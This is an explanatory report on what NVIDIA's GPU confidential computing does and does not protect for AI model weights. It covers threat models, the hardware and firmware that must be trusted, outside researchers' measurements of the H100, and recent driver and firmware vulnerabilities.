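# What NVIDIA GPU confidential computing does and does not protect for model weights

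## Why model weights are exposed on other people's servers

NVIDIA GPU confidential computing (GPU-CC) is a mode of NVIDIA's data-center graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic when a large AI model runs. In this mode, the GPU and the server's main processor (CPU) form a closed area that the company running the server should not be able to read or alter. NVIDIA introduced the mode with its Hopper GPUs in 2023 and has kept it in the Blackwell and Rubin generations. Customers use it to protect the data they feed to a model, such as medical records, and the model's weights.

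### What one copy is worth

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. To run a language model, a computer turns text into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer. Developers store the weights in ordinary files, and anyone who can read those files can copy them without the owner noticing anything missing.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, explains why a thief needs only one copy of a model's weights. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief who has the weights avoids that expense. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and the architecture, meaning the arrangement of the layers, which a thief might infer from the structure of the weights. These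 prices are for 2023 models, but under any plausible update, training a model would still cost far more than running a stolen one. The owner also loses control permanently, because nobody can monitor or restrict how a stranger uses a copy on their own machine. RAND counted one certain, and arguably a second, irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and pointed to press reports about Meta's language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

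Weights do have a property that helps the defender: they are bulky and sit in known places. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, contrast them with research know-how, which spreads through code, chat messages and the heads of employees. An owner can isolate weights as a discrete digital object. (The two secrets overlap a little, since the weights can also reveal some of the techniques behind them.)

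A model with 70 billion parameters, or learned numbers, takes up 140 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. One H100, NVIDIA's main Hopper GPU, has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs at least two of them, and two leave 20 GB for everything else. The file is small enough to steal quickly, since a network link of 10 gigabits per second can transfer it in about two minutes. The largest models were already reaching terabytes when RAND wrote its report.

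### On disk, in transit and in use

Many model owners run their models on hardware that belongs to someone else, such as a cloud company or a customer. For example, NVIDIA lists an arrangement in which Dell and SpaceXAI put proprietary weights on customers' premises. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* says the biggest risk for model providers is that the infrastructure owner steals the weights. CoreWeave, a GPU cloud company, acknowledged in October 2026 that customers have typically had to trust a provider that may administer the encryption keys and have privileged access to the servers. Both companies sell a remedy for this problem, but the problem is real and follows from how a shared server works.

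Such a server runs a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines and gives each a share of memory and processor time. The customer's operating system runs inside a virtual machine, and on ordinary hardware the hypervisor can read all of that virtual machine's memory. The host operator is whoever controls the hypervisor, the host operating system and the management controller (a small separate computer for remote administration), and often owns the building too.

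The owner can encrypt the weights on disk and keep the key elsewhere, and standard protocols such as TLS encrypt the file again while it travels over a network. To run the model, however, software must decrypt the weights into memory, because the processor needs the actual numbers to multiply. NVIDIA's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes data in use as the part that remained at risk after the industry had learned to secure data on disk and in transit. Loading a model takes minutes, but the unencrypted weights may then stay in memory for weeks. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that during ordinary inference, a hypervisor, a host operating system, another tenant or a person with physical access can, with enough privilege, read the weights in host memory or on the connections between chips.

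Cryptographic methods such as homomorphic encryption allow computation on data that stays encrypted throughout. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) compares these methods with hardware isolation and finds that hardware isolation is faster and easier to deploy, but that its security depends on trust in the manufacturer and is hard to prove rigorously.

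### Why protecting the CPU was not enough

The hardware approach is called a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave. It is an isolated area where the processor works on unencrypted data and the host operator should be unable to look in or interfere. Intel's early version, SGX, required developers to split each program into a trusted and an untrusted part. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, the versions that matter for GPUs, instead enclose an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The CPU gives each CVM its own temporary key, and an encryption engine in the memory controller encrypts whatever the CVM writes to its private memory.

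The trusted computing base (TCB) is the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly and without malicious behavior for the protection to hold. A CVM removes the hypervisor from the TCB, but the CPU, its firmware and the operating system inside the CVM remain. A flaw in any of these can expose everything the CVM protects.

Attestation lets the owner of a secret check a machine before sending anything to it. The hardware signs a report of its identity and the firmware it is running. The owner, or a service acting for the owner, then compares the report with the values expected from a genuine machine.

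These protections cover only the CPU and its private memory. Disks, network cards and GPUs read and write memory on their own, and a CVM treats them as untrusted and blocks them from its private memory. This causes little trouble for disks and network cards, because software in the CVM can encrypt data before placing it in ordinary shared memory, and the device only has to store or transmit the ciphertext. A GPU, however, has to compute on the data. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of GPU-CC from IBM Research and Ohio State University, explain that code and data must eventually be plaintext in the GPU's own memory. That memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), chips inside the same package as the GPU. Data usually reaches it over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its add-in devices, where an attacker may intercept or tamper with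 it.

A CVM with an ordinary GPU attached would therefore protect the 140 GB of weights during loading, then send them unprotected to a device the host operator can access. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, also concludes that protecting only the CPU leaves weights exposed once the computation moves to the GPU.

### From prototypes to products

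Researchers worked on this gap for years before anyone sold a solution. Graviton (2018) proposed changes to the GPU's command processor, the unit that takes in work from the CPU. NVIDIA's designs are proprietary, so the team could evaluate the idea only in emulation. HIX (2019) changed the connection between CPU and GPU, but left PCIe and GPU memory open to attacks on the hardware. Gu and colleagues, who review both, trace the difficulty to the fact that only the manufacturer can alter a commercial GPU. An intermediate step came with the A100, the generation before Hopper. Microsoft's *Powering the next generation of trustworthy AI in a confidential cloud* describes a design in which the driver on the CPU and a small security processor on the GPU encrypt the transfers between them.

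The full version of Hopper's confidential computing entered early access in July 2023. Nertney warned in the white paper that developers should use only representative data and code until general release. NVIDIA later announced general availability for a CVM with a single GPU, in a post that its *Confidential Compute* index dates to 25 April 2024. At 2 bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model does not fit on a single H100. Hopper's multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted.

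Blackwell removed that restriction. Its HGX B200 and B300 servers support the mode across up to eight GPUs and encrypt the links between them, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. Corvex (2026), a small cloud company, announced in March 2026 that it was among the first to run this in production. NVIDIA launched Rubin in January 2026 and planned partner availability for the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). NVIDIA describes the NVL72 as one security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The evidence on Rubin so far is mostly announcements, and in October 2026 CoreWeave was still writing of what it "intends" to offer.

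Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that on 21 October NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, a new way to deploy confidential computing for developers of frontier models who want to use dedicated servers at third-party clouds. The model owner operates and verifies the whole machine, whereas previously the owner had a virtual machine on it.

### The path of a 140 GB file

The more common arrangement still uses a CVM. The owner encrypts the 140 GB of weights, uploads the file to the provider's storage and keeps the key elsewhere. At this stage the host operator can copy or delete the file but cannot read it. The host then starts a CVM and assigns GPUs to it. Software in the CVM collects signed reports from the CPU and the GPUs and sends them to a key service that the host does not control. If the reports pass the service's checks, the service releases the decryption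 key into the CVM's private memory.

The CVM then decrypts the file. The CPU's encryption engine ensures that the server's memory chips hold only ciphertext, but a sufficiently privileged program inside the CVM can read the weights in plaintext. The NVIDIA driver, also inside the CVM, arranges for the weights to be encrypted again under keys that the CVM shares with the GPU. This ciphertext goes into a bounce buffer in ordinary shared memory, and the GPU fetches it over PCIe. The GPU decrypts it and writes the result into the Compute Protected Region (CPR), the part of GPU memory that the host cannot reach. The process repeats for each piece of the file, and if the weights are split evenly between two H100s, each ends up with about 70 GB.

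The weights are unencrypted in the CPR, although *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes them as encrypted in GPU memory, and vendors often say that models stay encrypted during execution. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes an extra defence for weights in GPU memory, explains that the confidential mode controls who may read the HBM but does not encrypt its contents, because the GPU needs the weights at full speed on every pass through the model. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' account of the H100. Someone who could tap the memory chips directly would therefore get readable weights from the GPU's memory but only encrypted data from the CPU's.

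### Three adversaries

How well this arrangement protects the weights depends on who is trying to take them. The first kind of attacker is a host operator who works through software, such as a dishonest administrator or an intruder with an administrator's password. This attacker may control the boot firmware, the host operating system and the hypervisor, and may also load other firmware onto the GPU or move the GPU from one CVM to another. On an ordinary server, they could steal the model by doing little more than copying the server's memory. GPU-CC is designed mainly to stop this attacker. It does not prevent the operator from switching the machine off or observing some outward signs of the computation, such as its timing.

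Someone with physical access, such as a technician or a burglar, can also attach instruments to the PCIe connection or the memory modules. Gu and colleagues cite work from 2020 and 2021 in which researchers reconstructed deep-learning models by intercepting data on these lines, and they judge that encrypting both makes the attack harder. Reading the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) this way requires opening the GPU package, which would probably destroy the chip, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks. A cloud company has both physical access and control of the software, while a remote intruder who has taken over its hypervisor has only the software.

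The remaining adversary works from inside the CVM, through something the owner let in, such as a researcher's account, an inference server with an exploitable bug, or a software library that someone has tampered with. The hardware treats code run through any of these as the owner's own. NVIDIA's description of its confidential containers lists application vulnerabilities among the risks they do not cover. The CVM also holds every privilege needed to configure the GPU, so Gu and colleagues conclude that a compromise of the CVM undermines the GPU's protection as well. They add that published attacks on NVIDIA GPUs, for example through shared caches or injected code, typically assume direct access to the same GPU, which an intruder in the CVM has. The owner must rely on conventional software security to keep this adversary from copying the 140 GB of weights. RAND saw some opportunity for such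 security, because most uses of a model do not require free read access to the full weights, and an owner can put an interface that resists copying between the users and the file.

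## Which attackers NVIDIA says it defends against

A threat model lists which attacks a product is meant to stop and which it is not. NVIDIA has published several for GPU-CC since 2023. In all of them, NVIDIA says it defends against software attacks by the host operator, but in the newer ones it promises less protection against physical attacks and side channels.

### The 2023 list and its 2025 edition

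In Nertney's July 2023 white paper, NVIDIA set three goals for the H100. The host should be unable to read the code and data in the customer's virtual machine, it should be unable to alter them, and interposers on connections such as PCIe and the server's memory bus should not leak them. An interposer is a device fitted between two components to record the signals passing between them. Such equipment is not hard to get, because engineers commonly use it to debug new chips.

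The white paper puts five kinds of attack in scope:

- Software attacks, such as a hypervisor or another customer trying to read memory or a GPU that does not belong to it.
- Basic physical attacks, meaning the interposers just described.
- Software rollback, where the operator installs an old version of the firmware that NVIDIA signed before it fixed a flaw.
- Cryptographic attacks, which try to learn something from the ciphertext itself, for example that the same message has crossed the connection twice.
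- Data rollback and replay, where an attacker records a valid encrypted message and sends it again later.

NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service from its threat model. The text does not define "sophisticated". The closest it comes is saying that the GPU's HBM is unencrypted because NVIDIA considers memory inside the package secure against "common physical attack tools, such as interposers". The threat model therefore covers an attacker who fits a recorder to the PCIe connection, but not one who opens the package. It is unclear whether it covers attacks in between, such as disturbing the GPU's power supply to make it skip a check.

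A denial-of-service attack stops the work from running. Nertney's examples are a hypervisor that cuts the customer's network access or disconnects the GPU's power. Neither gives the operator the weights. The encryption keys are stored in slots that the hypervisor cannot access, and the system destroys them when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets.

The white paper also covers attacks by customers on the GPU. Cloud companies cannot vet every customer, so NVIDIA limits what customers can do to the GPU, in case a malicious one tries to damage it or make it unusable for the next customer. The GPU itself could also be malicious. It cannot read the CVM's private memory, but it could keep whatever the CVM sends it, so the owner has to verify that the GPU is genuine before any weights leave the CVM.

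*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) updates the white paper for the newer generation and keeps both lists unchanged, though the sentence introducing the mitigations still refers to the H100. The 2023 edition named both PCIe and NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs, as connections that an attacker might read, but the same passage now names only PCIe. On AMD processors, the 2023 edition required SEV-SNP, while the new one requires only plain SEV and recommends SEV-SNP for its protection against attacks on memory integrity (though a later passage still describes the mode as relying on SEV-SNP or Intel TDX). An owner who wants the second goal met, that the host cannot alter anything, should insist on SEV-SNP.

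### Three settings, and who chooses between them

The GPU has three settings. CC-Off has none of the confidential mode's firewalls or encryption. CC-On, the production setting, activates every protection. CC-DevTools is for developers diagnosing slow programs. It keeps CC-On's encryption and bounce buffers but opens the data paths that NVIDIA's profiling tools need.

Those tools read performance counters, which are hardware counts of events such as waits for memory. According to Nertney, someone could use the counters to infer what the device is doing, and they could enable side-channel attacks. CC-On therefore disables them, and DevTools re-enables them. The white paper does not estimate how much they would reveal about a model, but an owner should still never load valuable weights in DevTools, because that gives up a protection NVIDIA thought necessary. The mistake is easy to overlook because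 transfers stay encrypted and the program runs as usual. Developers can profile with random numbers in place of the weights and, if the architecture is also secret, do so on a machine they control.

The host operator, the main adversary in this threat model, chooses the GPU's CC setting by sending a command from the host over PCIe or through the management controller. The change takes effect only after a reset, during which the GPU blocks access to its memory until firmware has wiped it, so the operator cannot read weights already on a GPU by switching it to CC-Off. But the operator can hand over a GPU that was in DevTools from the start. The GPU's attestation report shows this, so the owner's key service must check the setting and release the key only if the GPU is in CC-On.

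### What NVIDIA means by a side channel

"Side channel" usually means a leak through effects such as timing, power use or shared caches (small, fast memories that several programs use). But the passage headed "Side-Channel Attacks" in the 2023 white paper is mostly about remote administration.

Technicians who log in to a server's management controller can do nearly everything they could do in front of the machine. They can use a virtual screen and keyboard, control the power, update firmware, and read the GPU's temperature and performance counters. Nertney warns that this access could be catastrophic in the wrong hands. In confidential mode, the H100 closes any management path that may reach the customer's data and limits the rest to anonymous information about the card's health. It also disables JTAG, an interface for debugging chips.

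This lockout matters for weights because a dishonest administrator could otherwise try to get around the encryption through a maintenance port. Nertney called this route "sideband" in 2023. Nertney and Mandakolathur changed the term to "side channel" in an otherwise nearly identical passage, but most security researchers would not call a maintenance port a side channel, because it is a direct way in. Only the performance counters, which the white paper covers next, are a side-channel risk in the usual sense. Neither edition discusses caches or timing in this passage. The editions also don't specify what "card health" includes, so it is unclear whether the operator can still read the GPU's temperature and power use, which can be side channels.

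Two other early statements sound broader. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI* lists side-channel attacks among the risks that remain with ordinary virtual machines, then presents confidential computing as a solution for processing data securely. Nertney writes that encrypting the GPU's commands and other driver data "prevents side channel attacks on the user data". Encryption hides the contents of those messages, but anyone watching the connection can still see when they are sent and how many there are.

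Neither of the white paper's two lists mentions side channels. NVIDIA's newer *Trust & Threat Model* is a chapter in a guide to running proprietary models in virtual machines on self-hosted servers, which NVIDIA last updated on 1 June 2026. It lists "side channels, or physical attack" among the things this setup does not protect against, but gives no further detail. An owner worried about caches or timing therefore has no promise from NVIDIA and has to judge the risk from published experiments.

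### What the 2026 guide leaves to others

The same chapter is the most useful of these documents for a model owner, because it is about weights. NVIDIA states what each party involved may see. The platform operator, who runs the server, has to keep it available and launch the CVM correctly, but should never have readable weights or the keys to them. Neither should the company that supplies the data or the developers who build applications on the model. This matters when a model runs on a customer's premises, where the customer may be the party most likely to steal the weights.

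According to the chapter, a host administrator should not be able to read the CVM's memory or attach standard debugging tools to the program inside it, and an attacker who copies the disk should not get unencrypted weights. More generally, people with privileged access to the host, storage, network or data center should not be able to see the weights "through normal platform control".

The guide lists more exclusions than the white paper. Two mainly threaten the customer's data: a malicious virtual-machine image from the model provider, and an application that logs what users send. Others could expose the owner's weights: side channels, physical attacks, vulnerable inference code inside the CVM, and a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service. Such an administrator could release the decryption key to an unauthorized machine, and the GPU's protections would then make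 no difference. The guide also excludes denial of service.

The guide's exclusion of "physical attack" is hard to reconcile with the white paper, where NVIDIA excludes only sophisticated attacks and promises protection from interposers. NVIDIA does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the guide covers a whole server, and Intel or AMD protects the server's memory bus. The GPU's PCIe traffic is still encrypted, so a device recording it should capture only ciphertext. But an owner who wants to rely on NVIDIA's commitments should plan on the narrower one and ask who has physical access to the server.

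NVIDIA's reference architecture for confidential containers (packaged applications that run inside small CVMs) falls between the two. It puts "most physical attacks" out of scope and tells operators to keep servers in physically secure data centers. It also describes a weakness that the white paper does not cover. Operators usually manage containers with Kubernetes, which assigns work to servers and supplies settings to applications. Confidential containers limit what Kubernetes can do to an application, but an application that relies on those settings may still be vulnerable. For example, someone who manipulates the settings for attached disks can connect the application to malicious storage on the host. NVIDIA's post on zero-trust AI factories adds that applications must secure their own network connections and choose suitable storage.

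NVIDIA's summaries are less careful. In the conclusion of its virtual-machine guide, NVIDIA says that "The model is secure" and that key release after attestation protects it from the infrastructure, the data owner and the platform operator. NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* offers data owners a hardware-backed guarantee that processing never exposes sensitive data to "any privileged insider", but the threat model excludes a compromised key-release administrator, who is a privileged insider. NVIDIA's July 2026 post on Blackwell's performance mentions no exclusions when it describes the protection of weights.

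### Rubin and bare metal

NVIDIA describes Rubin's protections broadly, with little detail about particular attackers. Its product page claims protection for the GPU's execution, memory and register states (registers are small stores that hold values during a calculation) across all 72 GPUs of the NVL72. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every bus, including the whole NVLink network. Blackwell already encrypts the links among up to eight GPUs, and Rubin would extend this to all 72. Even with encrypted links, timing or caches might still leak information, and the product page does not list which attacks are in or out of scope.

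Confidential Bare Metal, which Sina reported as an option from October 2026, changes who the adversary is because the provider no longer runs the hypervisor or the host operating system. NVIDIA places the provider outside the trusted boundary, but the server is still in the provider's building. The provider could therefore attack mainly through physical access, or through any management interface it still controls. The lockout of those interfaces and the exact limits on physical attacks would matter more than they do for a CVM.

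### Attacks in scope and out of scope

| Adversary and action | In scope? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Host operator reads or alters the CVM's data through software | Yes | Nertney; Nertney and Mandakolathur |
| Host operator installs old firmware with a known flaw | Yes | Nertney; Nertney and Mandakolathur |
| Attacker replays messages or attacks the encryption | Yes | Nertney; Nertney and Mandakolathur |
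| Administrator uses the management controller or JTAG to reach data on the GPU | Yes; locked out in confidential mode | Nertney; Nertney and Mandakolathur |
| Attacker reads performance counters | Yes in CC-On; counters are open in CC-DevTools | Nertney; Nertney and Mandakolathur |
| Technician fits an interposer to PCIe or the memory bus | Yes in the white papers; the 2026 guide excludes "physical attack" | Nertney; Nertney and Mandakolathur; NVIDIA |
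| Laboratory carries out a sophisticated physical attack | No | Nertney; Nertney and Mandakolathur |
| Attacker uses caches, timing or another side channel | In neither list of the white papers; excluded in the 2026 guide | Nertney; Nertney and Mandakolathur; NVIDIA |
| Intruder exploits vulnerable inference code inside the CVM | No | NVIDIA |
| Compromised administrator misuses attestation or key release | No | NVIDIA |
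| Host operator manipulates Kubernetes settings | Partly; the application must not rely on them | NVIDIA |
| Host operator cuts power or network access | No | Nertney; NVIDIA |

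## The hardware, firmware and drivers that must be trusted

NVIDIA's confidential computing can prevent the host operator from accessing the weights only if every part of the trusted computing base (TCB) works correctly. The TCB includes the CPU and GPU silicon, the firmware of several small processors, NVIDIA's drivers and the entire operating system of the CVM. Of the parts NVIDIA supplies, only the GPU kernel modules, the drivers that run in the core of the operating system, have public source code.

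### How outsiders studied a closed system

The most detailed outside account is a study that Gu and colleagues presented at MLSys 2026, a machine-learning systems conference. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) described much of the same work earlier. The team assigned one H100 to a CVM on a server with an AMD processor running SEV-SNP.

Because the kernel modules are open, the team could add logging code to them. They recorded every command the driver sent to the GPU's management firmware and decoded the log with 1,588 command codes from NVIDIA's software development kit. They timed memory transfers throughout the life of a CVM and wrote a program that deliberately caused memory faults to see how the GPU reports them. They also examined the shared memory from the hypervisor, which a dishonest host operator would control.

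CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs, is closed-source, so the team had to observe its behavior from outside. They wrote a small CUDA program and loaded a copy of OpenSSL, the encryption library that CUDA calls, modified to log each encryption and decryption.

The researchers had even less information about the firmware inside the GPU, mainly patents, talks and forum posts, and they label many of their conclusions about it as speculation. NVIDIA has shared little about these parts. When a developer asked on the company's forum how two of the GPU's security units work, the reply, in *About CE and SEC2*, was that the names are internal and that "we do not document these further". The study's evidence is therefore direct for the kernel drivers but mostly second-hand for the firmware. Its experiments cover only the H100. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA's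 security team.

### The units that do the security work

Three small processors and a set of copying circuits enforce the confidential mode inside the GPU. They are separate from the compute units that multiply the weights.

The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and controls whether the next piece of firmware may run. It starts as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the CPU, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. A flaw in the FSP would be among the most serious, because an attacker who could run their own code on it could approve altered firmware for the other processors.

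The GPU System Processor (GSP) initialises the GPU, manages its resources and takes commands only from the kernel driver. The driver and the GSP agree on a master secret, from which they derive all the keys that protect traffic between the CVM and the GPU. At the driver's request, the GSP can also read data from the Compute Protected Region (CPR), encrypt it and copy it to shared memory. Someone who controlled the GSP's firmware might use this function to copy out weights encrypted with their own key.

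The Secure Processor (SEC2) decrypts data that arrives from the CVM, checks the signatures on commands and wipes memory that programs have released. It cannot encrypt data, and Gu and colleagues could not determine why. Ordinary programs in the CVM, not just the kernel drivers, can send requests to SEC2, which gives an intruder with a low-privilege account more chances to exploit a bug in it. A compromised SEC2 could accept forged commands or fail to erase weights from released memory.

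The copy engines move data in bulk, including the weights. They encrypt whatever leaves the CPR, and they decrypt and check whatever enters it. Together with the GPU's memory management unit, they also confine the compute units to the CPR. If a GPU program tries to write outside that region, the hardware blocks the write and raises a fault, so a malicious program cannot simply copy the weights into memory that the host can read. A flaw that let a copy engine skip encryption would give the host operator plaintext weights, and NVIDIA might not be able to fix it with a software update because the engines are hardware.

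### From power-on to a working GPU

The host operator can write new firmware to a GPU's flash memory. Secure boot is meant to make this useless by having each stage check NVIDIA's signature on the next before running it. The H100's boot sequence is roughly as follows.

1. On boards that have an external root of trust, that chip starts first. It is a separate controller, the CEC1736 from the manufacturer Microchip. It controls the flash memory and checks the FSP's firmware there.
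2. The FSP starts from its Boot ROM, code that NVIDIA fixed in the chip at manufacture. The Boot ROM checks the same firmware a second time.
3. The GPU's firmware wipes the memory left over from earlier use, sets up the firewalls and only then opens the PCIe connection.
4. The NVIDIA driver, inside the CVM, waits until the FSP has finished. It then sends the FSP a message with the location of the GSP's first piece of firmware, called the FMC. The message also contains a hash (a short fingerprint of the file), a public key and a signature.
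5. The FSP checks the signature and starts the FMC, which in turn fetches, checks and starts the GSP's main firmware.
6. The GSP checks and starts SEC2. This happens out of sight inside the GPU, and Gu and colleagues could only guess that it works like the earlier steps.

The first two steps and the overall order come from answers in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* Gu and colleagues cite these answers as NVIDIA's own. The third step comes from *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a 2023 talk by Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, engineers from NVIDIA and Microsoft. The Linux documentation describes the fourth and fifth steps for both Hopper and Blackwell, so this part of the sequence changed little between the two generations.

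The public description of step 4 is incomplete. A signature that matches a key in the same message proves nothing by itself, since a forger could send their own key and signature. The FSP must therefore compare the key with something already fixed in the chip. Gu and colleagues suggest a key stored in hardware when they discuss SEC2, but neither they nor the Linux documentation explains how the FSP makes this comparison.

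Secure boot alone does not stop a rollback to old, flawed firmware, because that firmware still has a valid signature from NVIDIA. NVIDIA can revoke such versions, and the owner can use attestation to check which version is running.

The GPU allows a driver to load only once per boot. When the CVM and its driver exit, the GPU locks itself until the next reset, which wipes its memory. A host operator who shuts down the owner's CVM and starts another therefore cannot connect a new driver to a GPU that still holds the weights.

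### Conflicting accounts of the same chip

NVIDIA's own sources differ on which processor switches the GPU into confidential mode and which produces the signed attestation report. According to the patents that Gu and colleagues read, SEC2 does both. In the talk by Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the FSP does both, and SEC2 does not appear in the diagrams of the H100. In the forum thread on the root of trust, the report's signature comes from part of the GSP's firmware. The Linux kernel documentation supports the talk on the mode switch, because it lists the confidential mode among the settings that software can change through the FSP.

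One possible explanation is that NVIDIA reassigned the jobs between GPU generations. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* shows that SEC2 checked and started the GSP on Ampere, the A100's generation, whereas the forum thread describes the GSP starting SEC2 on Hopper. A patent may also describe a design that NVIDIA considered but did not build.

Gu and colleagues conclude that the disagreement has no security implications, since the owner has to trust both processors anyway. That is right for an owner deciding whether to use the system, but the disagreement matters more when someone finds a flaw in one of the processors. According to the patents, only SEC2 can read the GPU's private identity key, which proves to the owner that the GPU is genuine. If this is true of the H100, a flaw in the GSP would not expose the key, but an owner reading a security bulletin about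 the GSP cannot confirm that the H100 works this way.

### What the host can still read from the control registers

Drivers control a GPU through registers, which are small storage cells at fixed addresses. On the H100, they fill a 16 MB window on the PCIe connection. On an ordinary server, the host's administrators can read and change many of them. In confidential mode, a firewall hides most of the window but leaves some registers open so the host can still manage the GPU, for example by resetting it.

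To measure how much the firewall hides, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that acts as a dishonest host and reads the whole window four bytes at a time, which takes about 4.2 million reads. They ran it on one H100 in ordinary mode and another in confidential mode. On the ordinary GPU, 7.94% of the reads (about 333,000) returned a value and 80.25% returned an error code. On the confidential GPU, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error, and 1,042 reads still returned a nonzero value.

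The firewall therefore hides more than 99% of the readable fields, which is good evidence that it blocks reads. The scan did not test writes to the registers, and a host operator who can change a setting may do more damage than one who can only read it. The zeros are also ambiguous, because the firewall returns zero both for hidden registers and for addresses where nothing exists.

NVIDIA has not documented what the 1,042 open fields do. Together they hold about 4 KB, far too little to contain the weights, but a register can report on or control other hardware, so the fields' small size does not show that they are safe. The team identified one value that the host can see, a pointer that moves whenever the GPU records a memory fault. The host can use it to detect faults, but the team rates the risk as low because faults are rare. They ask NVIDIA to explain what the remaining fields are for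 and why the host needs them.

### Why the drivers and the guest operating system are inside the boundary

A smaller TCB would have been possible in principle. Intel's SGX keeps the operating system out of the TCB, but Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud point out that a program inside an SGX enclave cannot call the operating system's drivers. NVIDIA chose to protect a whole virtual machine instead. This lets existing CUDA programs run unchanged, but the driver and everything else in the virtual machine's operating system must be trustworthy.

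The kernel driver must be trusted because it agrees on the master secret with the GSP and derives the session keys. A second kernel module, the Unified Virtual Memory (UVM) driver, moves data between the CPU and the GPU and uses some of the same keys. CUDA's user-mode driver, which runs inside each program, must also be trusted. When Gu and colleagues logged its calls to OpenSSL, they saw it fetch keys from the kernel driver and use them for its own encryption. CUDA handles data such as the weights in unencrypted form before encrypting it, so a flaw or a deliberate leak in CUDA could expose all 140 GB as the model loads.

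The operating system's core, the kernel, has to be inside because it can read the memory of every program that it runs.

A driver can also expose secret data without being compromised, by placing it unencrypted in shared memory. Gu and colleagues explain that much of the GPU software was written before the confidential mode existed, when transfers through shared memory didn't need encryption, and that NVIDIA has to update each piece separately. They warn that developers may overlook some data. Outsiders can look for such mistakes in the open kernel modules, but not in the closed CUDA code that handles the weights.

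Cloud companies may add their own software that must also be trusted. On Azure, according to the 2023 talk, each CVM contains a small Microsoft hypervisor that runs with higher privilege than the customer's operating system and provides a software version of a security chip. The AMD processor measures this code so that the customer can identify it, but a model owner still has to trust code written by the host operator inside a CVM meant to keep that operator out.

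The table lists the trusted computing base (TCB) from the silicon upward. The entries in the middle column are inferences from what each part does, not attacks that anyone has demonstrated.

| Layer | What a flaw could give someone after the weights | Who can install a fix |
|---|---|---|
| CPU and its firmware | The CVM's memory, including weights and session keys | Host operator |
| GPU silicon, Boot ROM and identity key | Weights read from the CPR, or a fake GPU that passes as genuine | Nobody, if the flaw is in fixed hardware |
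| Firmware in the GPU's flash memory, including the FSP's | Control over which firmware the rest of the GPU runs | Host operator |
| GSP firmware | Session keys and a way to copy weights out of the CPR | Model owner, because it comes with the driver |
| SEC2 firmware | Forged commands, or weights left in memory after use | Unknown; NVIDIA has not published the update method |
| Kernel and UVM drivers | Session keys and control of the GPU | Model owner |
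| CUDA driver and runtime | Plaintext weights during loading | Model owner |
| Guest operating system | Everything in the CVM | Model owner |

### Flaws that NVIDIA has fixed

The drivers have needed regular security fixes. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026), published on 19 May, covers flaws in its GPU drivers, and TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* counts 14 of them. The affected products include Tesla, the name NVIDIA still uses for its data-center drivers.

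The worst flaw, recorded in MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187*, is in the Linux driver. It is a use-after-free, meaning that the driver continues to use memory after releasing it, when an attacker may have filled it with something else. The attacker might then run their own code, gain higher privileges or read confidential data. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026) rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10 and describes an attacker who already has a low-privilege account on the machine. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in new driver versions. OSG (2026), which advises research-computing sites on security, listed Linux driver branches R595, R580 and R535 as affected.

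Another flaw in the same bulletin lets an advanced attacker leak sensitive memory by exploiting a race condition, where the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24198* lists 595.71.05 and 580.159.03 as the fixed data-center versions.

In a confidential setup, the affected driver runs inside the CVM, so the attacker these records describe is someone with an account there. A successful attack could give a user with limited rights access to the weights. The host operator has no such account, but the driver also reads messages from shared memory that the host can alter, so the host might be able to exploit a bug in how the driver handles them. The severity scores are for ordinary machines, and the public records do not show whether the host could trigger any of the 14 flaws. An owner should install the fixes even if nobody else can log in to the CVM.

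Firmware flaws are harder for an owner to deal with. In September 2025 NVIDIA disclosed that a misconfiguration of the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware, could let an attacker set an unsafe level of debug access. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 4.2, with no expected loss of confidential data. RedGem's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) lists the affected firmware as versions up to 1.7.1 on Hopper servers and up to 1.2.0 on Blackwell servers. GCVE (2025) records a similar flaw in a component called LS10.

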